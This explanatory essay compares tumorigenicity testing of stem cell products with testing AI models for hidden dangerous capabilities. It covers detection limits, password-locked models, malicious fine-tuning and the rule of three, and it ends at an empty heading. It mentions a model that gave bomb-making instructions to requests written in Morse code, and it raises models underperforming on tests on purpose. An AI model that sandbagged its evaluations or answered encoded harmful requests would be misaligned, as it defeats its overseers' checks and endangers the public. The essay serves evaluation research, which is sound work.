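# What tumorigenicity testing for stem cell therapies suggests about screening AI models for latent dangerous capabilities

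## What can stay hidden in a cell product and in an AI model

Makers of cell therapies use tumorigenicity testing to find out whether the cells they plan to transplant could form a tumour. The concern is greatest for therapies grown from pluripotent stem cells, which can divide indefinitely and become any tissue in the body. A dose may contain millions of the intended heart or nerve cells and a few stray cells that grow into a tumour months or years later. Regenerative medicine has developed tests, dose limits, patient follow-up and stopping rules to manage this risk.

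Developers of general AI models have a similar problem. A model can pass its safety tests and reach users before anyone discovers that it can help with something seriously harmful. A *latent dangerous capability* is an ability to cause serious harm that a model has, or can easily acquire, but that its pre-release tests did not show.

No published work seems to compare the two fields in full. The *Singapore Consensus* (2025), a statement of AI safety research priorities that grew out of a meeting of more than 100 participants from 11 countries, briefly compares field tests of AI systems to drug trials, in that they may start small and widen gradually. Closer matches between particular cell hazards and AI hazards are inferences, and some are loose.

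### From stem cell to treatment

*Assessing Tumorigenicity in Stem Cell-Derived Therapeutic Products* (Wang, 2023) defines stem cells as cells that can renew themselves without limit under the right conditions and turn into other cell types when given the right chemical and physical signals. Embryonic stem cells raise ethical objections because they come from embryos. In 2006, Shinya Yamanaka's team created induced pluripotent stem cells (iPS cells) by introducing four genes into ordinary body cells, such as the fibroblasts that help make connective tissue, which returned them to a pluripotent state. Researchers have since turned patients' iPS cells into more than 100 cell types.

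The manufacturer starts with a cell bank, a stock of containers filled from one uniform pool of cells. It takes cells from the bank, lets them multiply, and then applies signals that push them towards the intended type. The final product may be a suspension for injection or a thin sheet of cells. *Japan grants conditional, limited approval to a stem cell-based therapy for Parkinson’s* (Jackon, 2026) describes Amchepry, a product that replaces the dopamine-producing brain cells that patients with Parkinson's disease lose. In September 2026 a Japanese hospital treated severe heart failure with sheets of iPS-derived heart muscle, the first such operation under public health insurance, according to Japan Today's *1st public insurance-covered iPS heart sheet surgery conducted in Japan*.

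Stem cells' unlimited division lets one cell bank supply many treatments, but it also makes the cells dangerous. Turning stem cells into heart or nerve cells is rarely complete, and Wang notes that a small number of pluripotent cells commonly persist. These residual undifferentiated cells can grow into a teratoma, a tumour of mixed tissues, and doctors have reported growths in a few patients after stem cell treatments. The manufacturer therefore has to use the cells' capacity for unlimited division during production and eliminate it before the product reaches patients.

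### What can go wrong with the cells

*In Vivo and In Vitro Studies for Evaluation of Tumorigenicity* (Sato, 2024) sorts the hazards into three types. Yoji Sato heads the Division of Drugs at Japan's National Institute of Health Sciences, whose work resembles that of the research arms of the US Food and Drug Administration.

A cell product can hide three kinds of hazard. The first is tumour-forming impurities, some of which are residual undifferentiated cells and others transformed cells. Transformed cells have acquired changes linked to tumour growth, such as the ability to divide indefinitely, and can arise during manufacture. The second hazard is genomic instability, a raised tendency of the cells' DNA to pick up errors, which makes a tumour cell more likely to appear. The third is mutations already present in the product, in genes with known links to cancer.

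Laboratories can count impurities, although how much harm a given number does may depend on where in the body they settle. Instability and mutations are much harder to interpret. Test methods differ between countries, and Sato concluded in 2024 that no information existed to predict the effect of either one in a specific product. Mutations are common even in healthy human tissue, so finding one is weak evidence that a product is unsafe. A Japanese group has made some progress by comparing the genomes of iPS-derived products with what grew after implantation into immunodeficient animals. Sato takes the results as a sign that copy-number changes (extra or missing copies of a stretch of DNA) may help predict abnormal tissue.

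Regulators have had to work around that ignorance. *Points to Consider Regarding Tests to Detect Undifferentiated Pluripotent Stem Cells/Transformed Cells* (2019), from Japan's Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare (MHLW), advises limiting how long the cells stay in culture, because no cell copies its genome with absolute stability there. Genomic tests supply background information about the product but do not determine whether it can go to patients.

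### Three purposes, two timetables

The ministry sorts tumorigenicity tests by purpose. One purpose is to check the cell bank. Scientists may inject the banked stem cells into animals to confirm that they multiply and form teratomas, which are tumours that pluripotent cells should be able to produce.

Another purpose is to measure impurities in the intermediate or final product. MHLW recommends laboratory methods, such as looking for molecules characteristic of pluripotent cells, and treats animal tests as optional. The choice of method matters because a test that detects one impurity can miss another. For example, highly malignant transformed cells grow in soft agar, a gel that gives cells nothing to cling to, but undifferentiated stem cells die when a technician separates them from one another for the test, so a product with many of them could pass.

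The remaining purpose is to see what the finished cells do at the transplant site, which only animal studies can show. The ministry wants the cells to go into a site equivalent to the one used in patients wherever possible, because the local tissue can affect whether a tumour forms and what type it is.

How long each of these tests takes largely determines whether a manufacturer can repeat it. *Quality control and non-clinical testing of iPSC- and ESC-derived medicinal products* (Gasiūnaitė, Tihaya and colleagues, 2026) reviews 50 reports from 2022 to 2024 and separates the tests a batch must pass before release from those that only characterise a product during development. Manufacturers run the release tests on every batch, and many are quick, such as counts of living cells, microscope inspection, checks for microbes, and methods that detect the proteins or gene activity of the wrong cell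 type.

Animal studies mostly happen once, during development. The typical study in the review used close to a hundred rodents with suppressed immune systems, and the median follow-up was five to ten months. According to Wang, the usual turnaround for a stem cell product is one to three months, which is too short for such a study before each release.

A few developers still found time for mouse tests before release. One team placed patches of iPS-derived heart muscle on the hearts of 10 immunodeficient mice and released the product for a clinical trial after 16 weeks without a tumour. Another used a four-month study in 50 mice as a release test for insulin-producing islet cells. For a third product, a six-week mouse study was among the quality tests that the Chinese regulator required. Freezing helped in all three cases because the makers could store the product as a single batch while they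 waited for the mouse results.

Genomic checks were less consistent, with only 11 of the 50 reports assessing genomic integrity in the end product. Gasiūnaitė and colleagues do not treat this as proof of neglect, because developers may have tested the cell bank instead or left results unpublished. The review therefore cannot establish how complete any developer's testing was.

### How an AI model reaches its users

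The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines general-purpose AI as models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks. A model is a computer program, usually trained on data, that turns inputs into outputs. Training starts with pretraining, often the stage that needs the most data and computing power. The model learns from web-scale material, which is too much for anyone to curate closely, so the developer has no inventory of what the model has learned. Post-training then refines the model for particular tasks.

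The developer then builds the model into a system by adding an interface, content filters and perhaps tools. With tools, the model can work as an agent that carries out multi-step tasks, such as creating files or taking actions on the web, with little human oversight. Deployment means releasing the model to users or using it inside a company, with any tools and permissions it has.

Evaluation means testing the model, ideally before that point. Testers may give it standard tasks, try to provoke harmful behaviour, or run an "uplift study", which compares people using the model with people working without it.

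A cell therapy company wants pluripotency gone by the end of manufacture and treats any trace of it in the product as contamination, whereas an AI company sells its model's generality. Knowledge of chemistry that helps a student may also help a poisoner, and the developer wants to keep most of it in the finished model, so a screener can't simply treat leftover generality as an impurity.

A screener can ask separately what a model can do, which is its capability, and what it tends to do, which is its propensity. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), which takes the distinction from work by Shevlane and colleagues in 2023, notes that the answer to one reveals little about the other. Showing that a system can complete a task does not establish when it will attempt the task, how reliably it will succeed, or whether its deployment permits the harm in question. The Japanese cell guidance similarly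 distinguishes a hazard, which is a potential source of harm, from risk, which combines the probability of the harm with its severity. In these terms, a dangerous capability is a hazard, and propensity is one of the things that determine the risk.

Neither question has a dependable test yet. The *Singapore Consensus* described current tests as "not yet sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability or behaviour". Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices to develop biological weapons. In July 2026, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) still listed fast, broad screening for unknown risks before release as a research priority.

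### Why a capability can surface late

A capability may become apparent only after release because the testers failed to elicit it, because it appears too rarely for them to catch, or because something changed after testing. Each of these failures most closely resembles a different hazard in cell products.

**Present but not elicited.** Elicitation means bringing out a model's full ability in a test, for example with better prompts, tools or further training. Models that fail a task without tools often succeed once testers provide them, an observation that *Frontier Lag* (2026) credits to the evaluation group Apollo Research. *Frontier Lag* calls a score reported without a description of the elicitation behind it "really just a claim about a testing configuration". The *Singapore Consensus* gives the example of a deployed system that consistently gave bomb-making instructions to people who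 asked in Morse code. Nobody discovered this until after release, although the system must have had the knowledge all along.

The cell hazard closest to a latent capability is a transformed cell that is present in the product but does not grow under test conditions. MHLW warns that cells which form no tumour under the skin of a mouse's back may form one elsewhere in the body. Cell testers also use a form of elicitation. They use mice with almost no immune defences and suspend the cells in a supportive gel to give any cell that can grow the best chance of doing so. But because transformed cells are physical objects, a laboratory can add a known number of similar cells to a sample and check whether its test detects them. Capabilities have no equivalent unit that a tester could count and add, and when a model fails a task, the tester often can't tell whether it lacks the ability or only needed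 a better prompt.

A harmful behaviour can be present in a model but rare, because the model's answers to the same request vary. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) found requests for which harmful answers appeared only after 10,000 or more samples, whereas ordinary evaluations take one sample or a few. If a request draws a harmful answer once in 10,000 tries, a tester who samples 100 answers will see none 99% of the time, but a million such requests from users would produce about a hundred. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) describe the same problem for models that handle billions of requests, and offer a way to forecast rare behaviour at up to a thousand times the volume tested. Much of this concerns propensity rather than capability, since the model could give the harmful answer from the start but seldom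 did.

Residual undifferentiated cells are a natural comparison for a model's latent dangerous capabilities, because there may be only a few among millions of cells and a small sample can easily miss them. The comparison is weaker for how much it takes to cause harm. Wang knows of no report suggesting that a single stem cell can form a tumour, as these cells survive and grow in clusters, but a single harmful answer from a model might be enough for a malicious user. That user can also keep asking until the model gives one, while no one deliberately searches a patient's graft for a cell that will grow into a tumour.

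A model may gain abilities after its evaluation through further training, new tools or different surroundings. Bengio and colleagues note that improvements increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after the initial training, so a test of an early version can go out of date. Surroundings matter even when the model stays the same. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* notes that benchmarks may omit features of real deployment, including its tools, users and permissions, but adds that such gaps create uncertainty and do not prove that a hidden danger exists.

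Genomic instability is the closest equivalent to further training of a model, because an unstable cell can pass every test and then turn cancerous after the transplant. MHLW accepts that animal studies cannot run long enough to rule this out, and advises clinics to plan follow-up, surgery and drug treatment in advance. Giving a model new tools and permissions seems more like changing the transplant site, which puts the same cells in different tissue.

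Cell products and AI models differ in what causes them to change after release. Cells mutate by chance inside one patient, and they stay there. A model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned, do not change by themselves, so somebody has to retrain the model or connect it to something new. The developer of a closed model controls any retraining and can test the model again afterwards. Once the weights are public, the developer loses that control, and anyone who alters a copy can share it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes the safeguards on such models as relatively easy to remove and the spread of the risk as irreversible.

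## Finding out how little a test can detect

A negative result from a tumorigenicity test means little until the laboratory knows how many dangerous cells the test could have missed. Laboratories measure this with a *spiked control*, a sample to which they have added a known number of those cells. The smallest number that the test reliably finds is its *limit of detection*. If developers can't produce a spiked control for an animal study, MHLW advises them to reconsider whether the study is worth running, because it would be hard to tell whether a negative result was true.

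### How a laboratory sets the limit

Kuroda, Yasuda and colleagues (2012), in *Highly Sensitive In Vitro Methods for Detection of Residual Undifferentiated Cells*, followed the procedure for retinal pigment epithelium (RPE), a layer of pigmented cells behind the retina. One of their tests was flow cytometry. Technicians add fluorescent antibodies that stick to a marker, a molecule characteristic of the cells they want to find. A machine then sends the cells through a laser beam one at a time and counts those that glow. The marker here was TRA-1-60, which pluripotent cells carry.

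1. **Measure the background.** The team tested five batches of ordinary RPE cells that contained no stem cells. A few ordinary cells glow anyway: on average 26.6 in every 100,000, with a standard deviation of 15.6.
2. **Set a threshold.** The convention is the average plus 3.3 standard deviations, which here gives 26.6 + 3.3 × 15.6 = 78.1 glowing cells. If the background follows a bell curve, it will exceed that by chance about once in 2,000 runs, although five batches give only a rough idea of the spread.
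3. **Add known amounts of the hazard.** The team mixed iPS cells into ordinary RPE cells at 0.1% and 0.01%, and counted 130 and 19 glowing cells per 100,000.
4. **Test the product.** RPE cells that the team had grown from iPS cells gave a count of six.

At 0.1%, a sample of 100,000 cells should hold 100 stem cells. Adding the background gives about 127, close to the 130 that the team counted. At 0.01% there should be only ten, which were too few to distinguish from the background. The team set the detection limit at 0.1% because only that sample had exceeded the threshold. The count of six in the real product meant only that stem cells made up no more than 0.1% of it, not that the sample held six stem cells or none.

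### Tests for leftover stem cells

A laboratory can lower the detection limit by finding a marker that ordinary cells lack. Quantitative PCR measures how active a gene is. The laboratory extracts RNA, the molecule that cells copy from their active genes, converts it into DNA and then doubles the DNA in repeated cycles. The fewer cycles it takes for a signal to appear, the more of the gene's RNA the sample contained.

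Kuroda and colleagues compared seven genes that are active in iPS cells. One, c-Myc, was also active in ordinary RPE cells, at about 25% of its level in iPS cells, which would hide a small number of iPS cells. Nanog and Oct3/4 were better markers. When the team mixed iPS cells into RPE cells, it could detect them at 1% with Nanog and at 0.1% with Oct3/4. LIN28 gave no signal in ordinary RPE cells, and with it the team could detect iPS cells at 0.01%, the smallest proportion it added.

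The 0.002% detection limit that later papers quote for this test is less certain than it looks. The usual formula requires an average background signal, and there was no background to average, so the figure came from the product itself. An early batch of iPS-derived RPE cells showed LIN28 activity at 0.002% of the level in pure iPS cells. One iPS cell among 50,000 would produce that reading, and the reaction used RNA from about 50,000 cells. But many partly converted cells with a trace of LIN28 each could also produce it. Readings this faint are also unstable, and the protocol that MHLW reproduces counts any signal that first appears after 35 cycles as "not detected".

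Droplet digital PCR divides the sample into tiny droplets before copying the DNA. The laboratory then counts the droplets that light up, so a rare molecule no longer has to be detected against the whole sample. MHLW lists a detection limit of 0.001% for iPS cells among heart muscle cells, again using LIN28. The result can change markedly depending on how bright a droplet must be to count as positive.

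Both kinds of PCR destroy the cells they test. For a developer who can't spare any cells, MHLW lists a test of the fluid in which the cells grew. It measures a molecule that stem cells release, takes at most three hours and has a detection limit of 0.05%.

All of these methods detect molecules, which may not come from a living stem cell. A culture test detects living stem cells by growing them. *A Novel In Vitro Method for Detecting Undifferentiated Human Pluripotent Stem Cells* (Tano, Yasuda and colleagues, 2014) describes a test that uses a growth medium designed for stem cells and dishes coated with laminin-521, a protein that lets stem cells survive separation from their neighbours. After about a week, a surviving stem cell has grown into a colony that a technician can see.

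The team added 1,000, 100 and 10 iPS cells to samples of 100,000 mesenchymal stem cells, which can form bone, cartilage and fat but are not pluripotent. The samples produced an average of 362, 42.5 and 6 colonies, so between a third and two-thirds of the iPS cells formed colonies. With a second line of iPS cells, six cells among 600,000 produced a colony. The team reported a detection limit of 1 in 10,000 for the first line and 1 in 100,000 for the second. The two lines grew equally well on their own, and the team suspected that the surrounding cells affected them differently. Sato reported in 2024 that an improved version of the test could detect one iPS cell among 5 million other cells.

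| Test | What it registers | Time | Limit in the studies above | Range in Gasiūnaitė and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flow cytometry | Marker protein on single cells | 1 day | 0.1% | 0.002–0.2% |
| Quantitative PCR | RNA from a marker gene | About 6 hours | 0.002% | 0.001–0.38% |
| Droplet digital PCR | RNA from a marker gene, droplet by droplet | About 6 hours | 0.001% | 0.0001–0.001% |
| Stem cell culture | Living stem cells | About a week | 0.001–0.01%, later 0.00002% | 0.0005–0.005% |

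The ranges in the last column overlap a great deal. The best flow cytometry result was nearly 200 times as sensitive as the worst quantitative PCR result, although PCR has the better reputation. A developer therefore can't take its detection limit from a paper that used the same type of test, and has to measure it by spiking its own product. Some laboratories improve on quantitative PCR by concentrating the stem cells first, either by pulling them out with magnetic beads or by letting them multiply. Sato's limit of 1 in 5 million is 25 times lower than the best culture result in the review, so it is probably what a specialist laboratory can reach rather than what most developers achieve.

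### Tests for transformed cells

Transformed cells may not share a marker, so laboratories test their behavior, for example whether they grow in soft agar, where most normal cells die. In the conventional test, the laboratory leaves the cells in the agar for several weeks and then measures the total DNA from the colonies.

Kusakawa, Yasuda and colleagues (2015), in *Ultra-sensitive detection of tumorigenic cellular impurities in human cell-processed therapeutic products*, examined how well this works for HeLa cells, a standard cervical cancer line in many laboratories. The group had earlier calculated a detection limit of 0.02%. When the team added three HeLa cells to 10,000 mesenchymal stem cells (0.03%), it could see colonies, but the DNA signal did not reliably exceed the threshold. It did at 0.1%. Even the calculated limit would be too high for some treatments, because a heart patient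 may need 200 million mesenchymal stem cells, and 0.02% of those is 40,000 cells.

The team's digital version of the test checks each of many small wells for a colony instead of measuring the total DNA. The researchers mixed one HeLa cell into 10 million mesenchymal stem cells and divided the mixture among 160 wells. After 30 days they stained the contents with two dyes, which distinguish living colonies from debris, and dissolved the agar. Any colony then sank to the bottom, where an automated microscope could focus on it. One colony is easy to see in a well that started with 62,500 cells, but its DNA would be too small a share of the total from 10 million cells to detect.

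This test found the colony in four of six runs, and gave no false alarms in six runs without HeLa cells. It may have missed the other two because not every HeLa cell forms a colony. In a separate experiment, only about 70% of single HeLa cells formed one among mesenchymal stem cells. So the test can detect 1 HeLa cell in 10 million but sometimes misses it, and a laboratory has to repeat the test before relying on a negative result.

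Soft agar finds only highly malignant cells. A laboratory can detect cells that divide indefinitely but have not become malignant by growing a sample for at least four weeks and comparing it with a spiked sample. MHLW lists detection limits for this method of 1 in a million for HeLa cells and 1 in 100,000 for immortalised stem cells from fat.

### How the host animal changes the result

Animal tests also have limits of detection, which laboratories express as the number of tumour-forming cells an animal must receive. TPDmin is the smallest number tested that produces any tumour, and TPD50 is the number that produces tumours in half of the animals. Lower numbers mean a more sensitive test.

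Kanemura, Go and colleagues (2014), in *Tumorigenicity Studies of Induced Pluripotent Stem Cell (iPSC)-Derived Retinal Pigment Epithelium (RPE)*, measured how much the test's sensitivity depends on the choice of mouse. They injected HeLa cells under the skin of four strains, in doses rising tenfold from one cell to a million, and watched the mice for up to 36 weeks. Some mice received the cells in Matrigel, a gel that helps transplanted cells grow.

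| Mouse strain | Missing immune cells | TPD50 with Matrigel | TPD50 without Matrigel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nude | T cells | 10^3.5 (about 3,200) | 10^4.9 (about 79,000) |
| SCID | T and B cells | 10^2.5 (about 320) | 10^3.83 (about 6,800) |
| NOD-SCID | T and B cells | 10^2.17 (about 150) | 10^3.5 (about 3,200) |
| NOG | T, B and natural killer cells | 10^1.1 (about 13) | 10^3.97 (about 9,300) |

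With Matrigel, nude mice needed about 250 times as many HeLa cells as NOG mice to develop tumours. Without Matrigel, NOG mice were no more sensitive than SCID mice, so their weaker immune systems helped most in combination with the gel. These numbers are statistical estimates. In nude mice with Matrigel, for example, the TPD50 was 3,200 cells, which falls between two of the doses tested, but the smallest dose that produced a tumour was 10,000 cells.

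Even so, the differences are large enough to change whether a product passes. A product with 300 HeLa-like cells per injection would probably pass in nude mice and fail in NOG mice. An older World Health Organization procedure injects 10 million cells into each of ten nude mice, but it is meant for cells used to manufacture biological medicines, not for cells that doctors transplant. MHLW considers nude mice too insensitive for finding small numbers of tumour-forming cells in a transplant product.

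The best mouse test is still less sensitive than the best culture test. Sato reports that, under the most favourable conditions, 631 iPS cells are enough to produce tumours in half of NOG mice (the TPD50). If each mouse receives 10 million cells, that is an impurity of about 0.006%, which is 300 times the detection limit of the improved culture test. Kanemura and colleagues found a TPD50 of about 130 for the same iPS cell line in the same mouse strain, so results can differ several-fold between laboratories even when the cells and mice match.

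The healthy cells in the product also affect the result. Gropp, Shilo and colleagues (2012), in *Standardization of the Teratoma Assay for Analysis of Pluripotency*, found that 100 embryonic stem cells could form a teratoma in immunodeficient mice when injected with supporting cells and Matrigel. When they mixed the stem cells with 500,000 retinal pigment epithelial (RPE) cells, no mice developed a teratoma at doses of 5,000 stem cells or fewer, and only two of five did at 10,000.

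One reason may be that RPE cells release a protein that kills stem cells, an effect Kanemura and colleagues had reported earlier. Whatever the cause, a laboratory that measured its detection limit with stem cells alone would have overestimated the test's sensitivity a hundredfold. This is a good reason to add the spike to the product's own cells.

### What every result takes for granted

A test that is sensitive to some dangerous cells may not detect others at all. The clearest case is the soft agar test, because undifferentiated stem cells die in soft agar. Kuroda and colleagues added a drug that helps separated stem cells survive, but still none grew. *Tumorigenicity assay essential for facilitating safety studies of hiPSC-derived cardiomyocytes* reports that three lines of iPS cells also failed to grow, while HeLa cells formed colonies within 10 days when they made up 1% of a sample.

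LIN28 can also overstate how many pluripotent cells remain. Tano and colleagues followed iPS cells as they turned into mesenchymal stem cells. On day 6, the activity of Oct3/4 and Nanog had dropped to 7.3% and 4.8% of the starting level, but LIN28 was still at 86.4%. Someone relying on LIN28 would have concluded that most of the cells were still pluripotent, when the culture test put the share between 0.01% and 0.1%. By day 14, the culture test found no pluripotent cells, although LIN28 activity was still at 17.2%.

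LIN28 evidently stays on for a while in partly converted cells, at least in those becoming this cell type. A review, *Elimination of tumorigenic pluripotent stem cells from their differentiated cell therapy products*, lists other markers that laboratories have used, including the gene ESRG and several RNA molecules that don't code for proteins. Each marker needs the same check in every new product.

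All of these limits assume that the unknown impurity behaves like the control, an assumption MHLW states several times. This is fairly safe for leftover stem cells, since the control can come from the same cell bank as the product. It is much weaker for transformed cells, because nobody knows in advance what kind of cell will arise. MHLW recommends a control that resembles the expected impurity, or a well-studied line such as HeLa if there is no basis for predicting the impurity.

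The choice of cancer line affects how little the test can detect. Kusakawa and colleagues tried three other cancer lines in soft agar and found that one formed colonies about as readily as HeLa, while the other two grew poorly. When Kuroda and colleagues added an ovarian cancer line to RPE cells, the conventional test detected it only at a concentration of 1%, ten times the concentration needed for HeLa in mesenchymal stem cells. If a product contained transformed cells that grew poorly in agar, the laboratory would miss them more often than its stated limit implied.

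### What a spiked control would be for an AI model

To measure a test's limit, an AI evaluator would need a model with a known ability that ordinary testing does not show. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) describes how to create one by fine-tuning (training an existing model further on selected examples). The researchers trained a language model to give strong answers when the prompt contained a password, and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model.

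The password serves the same purpose as the cell count. Researchers can use it to measure what the model can do, then test the model without it to see what an uninformed tester would see. They can then try to recover the ability without the password and compare the result with the score the password gives. Suppose a model solves 20% of a set of problems when locked and 80% with the password. A method that raises the locked score to 65% has recovered 45 of the 60 missing percentage points, or three-quarters. The choice of password made very little difference to the results, so they don't seem to depend on one odd phrase.

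Fine-tuning on a few high-quality demonstrations was often enough to recover the full ability. It could also unlock skills that the demonstrations did not cover, even skills behind a different password. When the researchers could only score the model's attempts, reinforcement learning, which rewards the better attempts, often worked too, but they considered fine-tuning less reliable without good demonstrations. That is a serious limitation for dangerous capabilities, because a demonstration has to come from someone who can do the task, and nobody could write one for a hidden ability that exceeded that of human experts.

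*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter, van der Weij et al., 2025) compared several ways of recovering a hidden ability from password-locked models and from a new type based on circuit breaking, a safety technique that acts on a model's internal activity. The new type was harder to unlock. On multiple-choice questions, better prompts recovered the ability from both types, but steering, which adjusts a model's internal activity while it runs, did not. On a programming task, only fine-tuning recovered the ability from the new type.

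An evaluator who had validated a prompting method on multiple-choice questions could therefore have badly misjudged a model's programming ability. This would be like validating soft agar with HeLa cells and then using it to look for stem cells. A score for an elicitation method means little unless we know which task and type of hidden ability it was tested on.

Cell testing suggests two extensions, though these are inferences and not established methods in AI. Evaluators could vary the number of demonstrations in steps to find how many recover half of the missing performance. That number would be a counterpart of TPD50 and would let them compare elicitation methods as Kanemura and colleagues compared mice. They could also plant the ability in a copy of the model they intend to screen, not in an older or smaller one. Gropp and colleagues found that their test became a hundred times less sensitive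 when they placed the same stem cells among RPE cells, and an elicitation method could likewise be much less effective in a different model.

### Fine-tuning as the permissive host

The closest equivalent in AI evaluation to a NOG mouse with Matrigel is training a model to be as capable of harm as possible. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI did this before releasing gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download.

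The team called its method malicious fine-tuning. For biology, it trained the model with reinforcement learning on tasks related to creating biological threats, and let it browse the web. For cybersecurity, it trained the model as an agent on capture-the-flag challenges, which require breaking into a practice system. It then compared the resulting models with other open and closed models.

Even after this training, gpt-oss performed worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had placed below its "High" capability level in both areas. Compared with other open-weight models, gpt-oss may have slightly increased the biological capability available to the public, but not substantially. The results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model.

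The comparison with o3 helps decide whether a release makes matters much worse, but it does not measure absolute safety. If the tests of o3 missed something, the comparison would carry that error over to gpt-oss.

Malicious fine-tuning is also less conservative than the most sensitive mouse test. A NOG mouse resists transplanted cells less than most patients would, since even patients on immunosuppressive drugs keep some defences. An AI evaluator has no comparable margin, because someone who downloads the weights can train the model for longer or wait for better tools and methods. The result therefore shows how dangerous one well-equipped team could make the model at the time, and others may later make it more dangerous.

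Another difference is that fine-tuning can teach a model something new, whereas an immunodeficient mouse mainly allows existing tumour cells to grow. This may not matter when screening open-weight models, because a dangerous ability that a model can easily acquire also counts as a latent dangerous capability. But how easily the model acquires it depends on the training required, so the amount of training is part of the result. If an ability appears after ten demonstrations, the model almost certainly had most of it already. If it takes months of specialist work and a large collection of expert data, the trainers supplied much of it, and few attackers could do the same. Evaluators should therefore report the data, computing power and expertise used in the fine-tuning alongside the final score.

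### Whether planted abilities are too easy to find

A planted ability may be easier to recover than a natural one. A password-locked model had the full skill before the researchers locked it, and the lock was the last thing they added. Training on one skill could also free others, which suggests that a single change undid the lock. An ability that nobody planted may have no single lock to undo. It might consist of scattered knowledge that becomes dangerous only when someone gives the model the right tools and breaks the task into suitable steps. A method that recovered nine out of ten planted abilities might therefore find a much smaller share of natural ones.

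This objection limits what a success can prove, but a failure is still informative. If a method can't find an ability that the evaluators planted, they have no reason to trust it to find one that nobody knows about. A laboratory would similarly reject a test for transformed cells that missed HeLa cells.

Evaluators can also make the planted abilities harder to find, as Hofstätter and colleagues did, and use several kinds, as Kusakawa and colleagues did with their cancer lines. The bias could also run either way. Some natural abilities may be easier to recover than planted ones, because nobody trained the model to withhold them and they need only a better prompt or a tool. The recovery rate for planted abilities is therefore best treated as a check on the method, not as an estimate of the share of natural abilities it would find.

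The AI control depends on the same assumption as the cell control, that the unknown hazard behaves like the known one. A model may also underperform in a test on purpose, which cells cannot do.

Cell researchers have a partial remedy for unrepresentative controls. Some human cancers rarely grow in animal tests, so MHLW suggests consulting studies in which researchers transplanted patients' cancers into animals. The AI equivalent would be an ability that users discovered only after a model's release. For example, one system gave bomb-making instructions to people who asked in Morse code. An evaluator could run a current test on the old model and check whether it finds the ability. Test designers will include any case they already know about, so the evaluator would have to keep some cases secret from them.

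## What a clean result proves

A test that can detect a hazard will still sometimes miss it, as the digital soft agar test did in two of six runs. To interpret a clean result, a laboratory needs to know how often a contaminated product would pass by chance. The calculation is simple, and AI evaluators can use the same formulas.

### How often a test misses the hazard

Suppose an impurity causes a tumour in a fraction p of the mice that receive it. Each mouse then stays free of tumours with probability 1 − p. If the mice are independent of one another, the probability that all n of them stay free is 1 − p multiplied by itself n times:

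chance of missing the hazard = (1 − p)^n

According to Sato, a NOG mouse that receives 10 HeLa cells among a million mesenchymal stem cells has a 17% chance of developing a tumour. A group of six mice would therefore miss this contamination 33% of the time (0.83^6), and a group of ten 16% of the time. A laboratory needs 17 mice to bring the chance of a miss below 5%.

| Share of mice that develop tumours | Chance that 6 mice miss it | Chance that 10 mice miss it | Mice needed for a chance below 5% |
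|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.6% | 0.1% | 5 |
| 17% | 33% | 16% | 17 |
| 5% | 74% | 60% | 59 |
| 1% | 94% | 90% | 299 |

The top row also corresponds to a real case. According to MHLW, the test in NOG mice detects 1,000 iPS cells among 250,000 RPE cells half the time. The same ten mice would almost certainly reveal that contamination but could easily miss the HeLa cells.

Repeating a good laboratory test is usually cheaper than adding mice. The digital soft agar test detects one HeLa cell in 10 million about two-thirds of the time, so three runs would all miss it only about 4% of the time. The mouse test needs 17 animals and at least 16 weeks to detect contamination 100 times as concentrated with similar confidence.

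MHLW tells laboratories to calculate the chance of a false negative whenever a product causes no tumours. For p, they use the tumour rate at TPDmin, the smallest dose of the control cells that produced any tumour. If that dose caused tumours in two of ten mice, p is 0.2, and a product containing the same number of these cells would pass a ten-mouse test 11% of the time. A larger impurity would be easier to find, but a clean result is only weak evidence against a smaller one.

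The ministry considers six mice generally enough to capture the variation between animals, but it prefers groups of at least ten that can still be evaluated at the end of the study. It says it prefers ten because transplants are difficult and some mice die. Ten is also better by the formula, because going from six mice to ten halves the chance of missing Sato's HeLa cells.

A mouse without a tumor counts as evidence only if the transplanted cells survived. MHLW wants laboratories to examine the cells even when no lump has grown, and to show that they stayed alive until the examination. If the cells had died early in four of ten mice, only six mice would count, and the chance of missing the HeLa cells would be 33% instead of 16%.

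The value of p is also uncertain because it comes from a small number of animals. One tumour in six mice gives a rate of 17%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.4% to 64%. If the true rate were 5%, a test on ten mice would miss the contamination 60% of the time. Small control groups can also make TPDmin look too high. A dose that causes tumours in 5% of mice will usually cause none in a group of ten, so the laboratory would probably record a larger dose as the minimum.

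Laboratories use rodents partly because they need large numbers of animals, although primates resemble patients more closely. Kawamata, Kanemura and colleagues (2015), in *Design of a Tumorigenicity Test for Induced Pluripotent Stem Cell (iPSC)-Derived Cell Products*, note that pigs without working immune systems exist, but do not consider them cost-effective for large statistical studies.

### The rule of three

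Nobody knows p for an unknown hazard. A laboratory can instead ask how high p could be before a clean result became implausible. The usual cut-off is 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, if n trials produce no events, the 95% upper bound on the event's rate is about 3/n. For 100 mice with no tumours, the bound is 3%. For ten mice, the approximation is rough and the exact bound is 26%, so a product that causes tumours in a quarter of mice could plausibly pass.

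The bound is the highest rate that remains plausible, and the true rate may be zero. A developer who wants 99% confidence uses 4.6 instead of 3.

A laboratory can also use the rule to work out how many cells to sample. Suppose one cell in 5 million is an undifferentiated stem cell, the detection limit Sato reports for the improved culture test. A sample of 5 million cells would contain one stem cell on average, but 37% of such samples would contain none. The laboratory would need to sample 15 million cells to have a 95% chance of including at least one.

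That assumes the test detects every stem cell in the sample. In the original version of the culture test, only a third to two-thirds of the stem cells grew into colonies. If half do, the laboratory needs to test 30 million cells. It can't give those cells to a patient afterwards, and a small batch may not have that many to spare.

### No failures in 10,000 prompts

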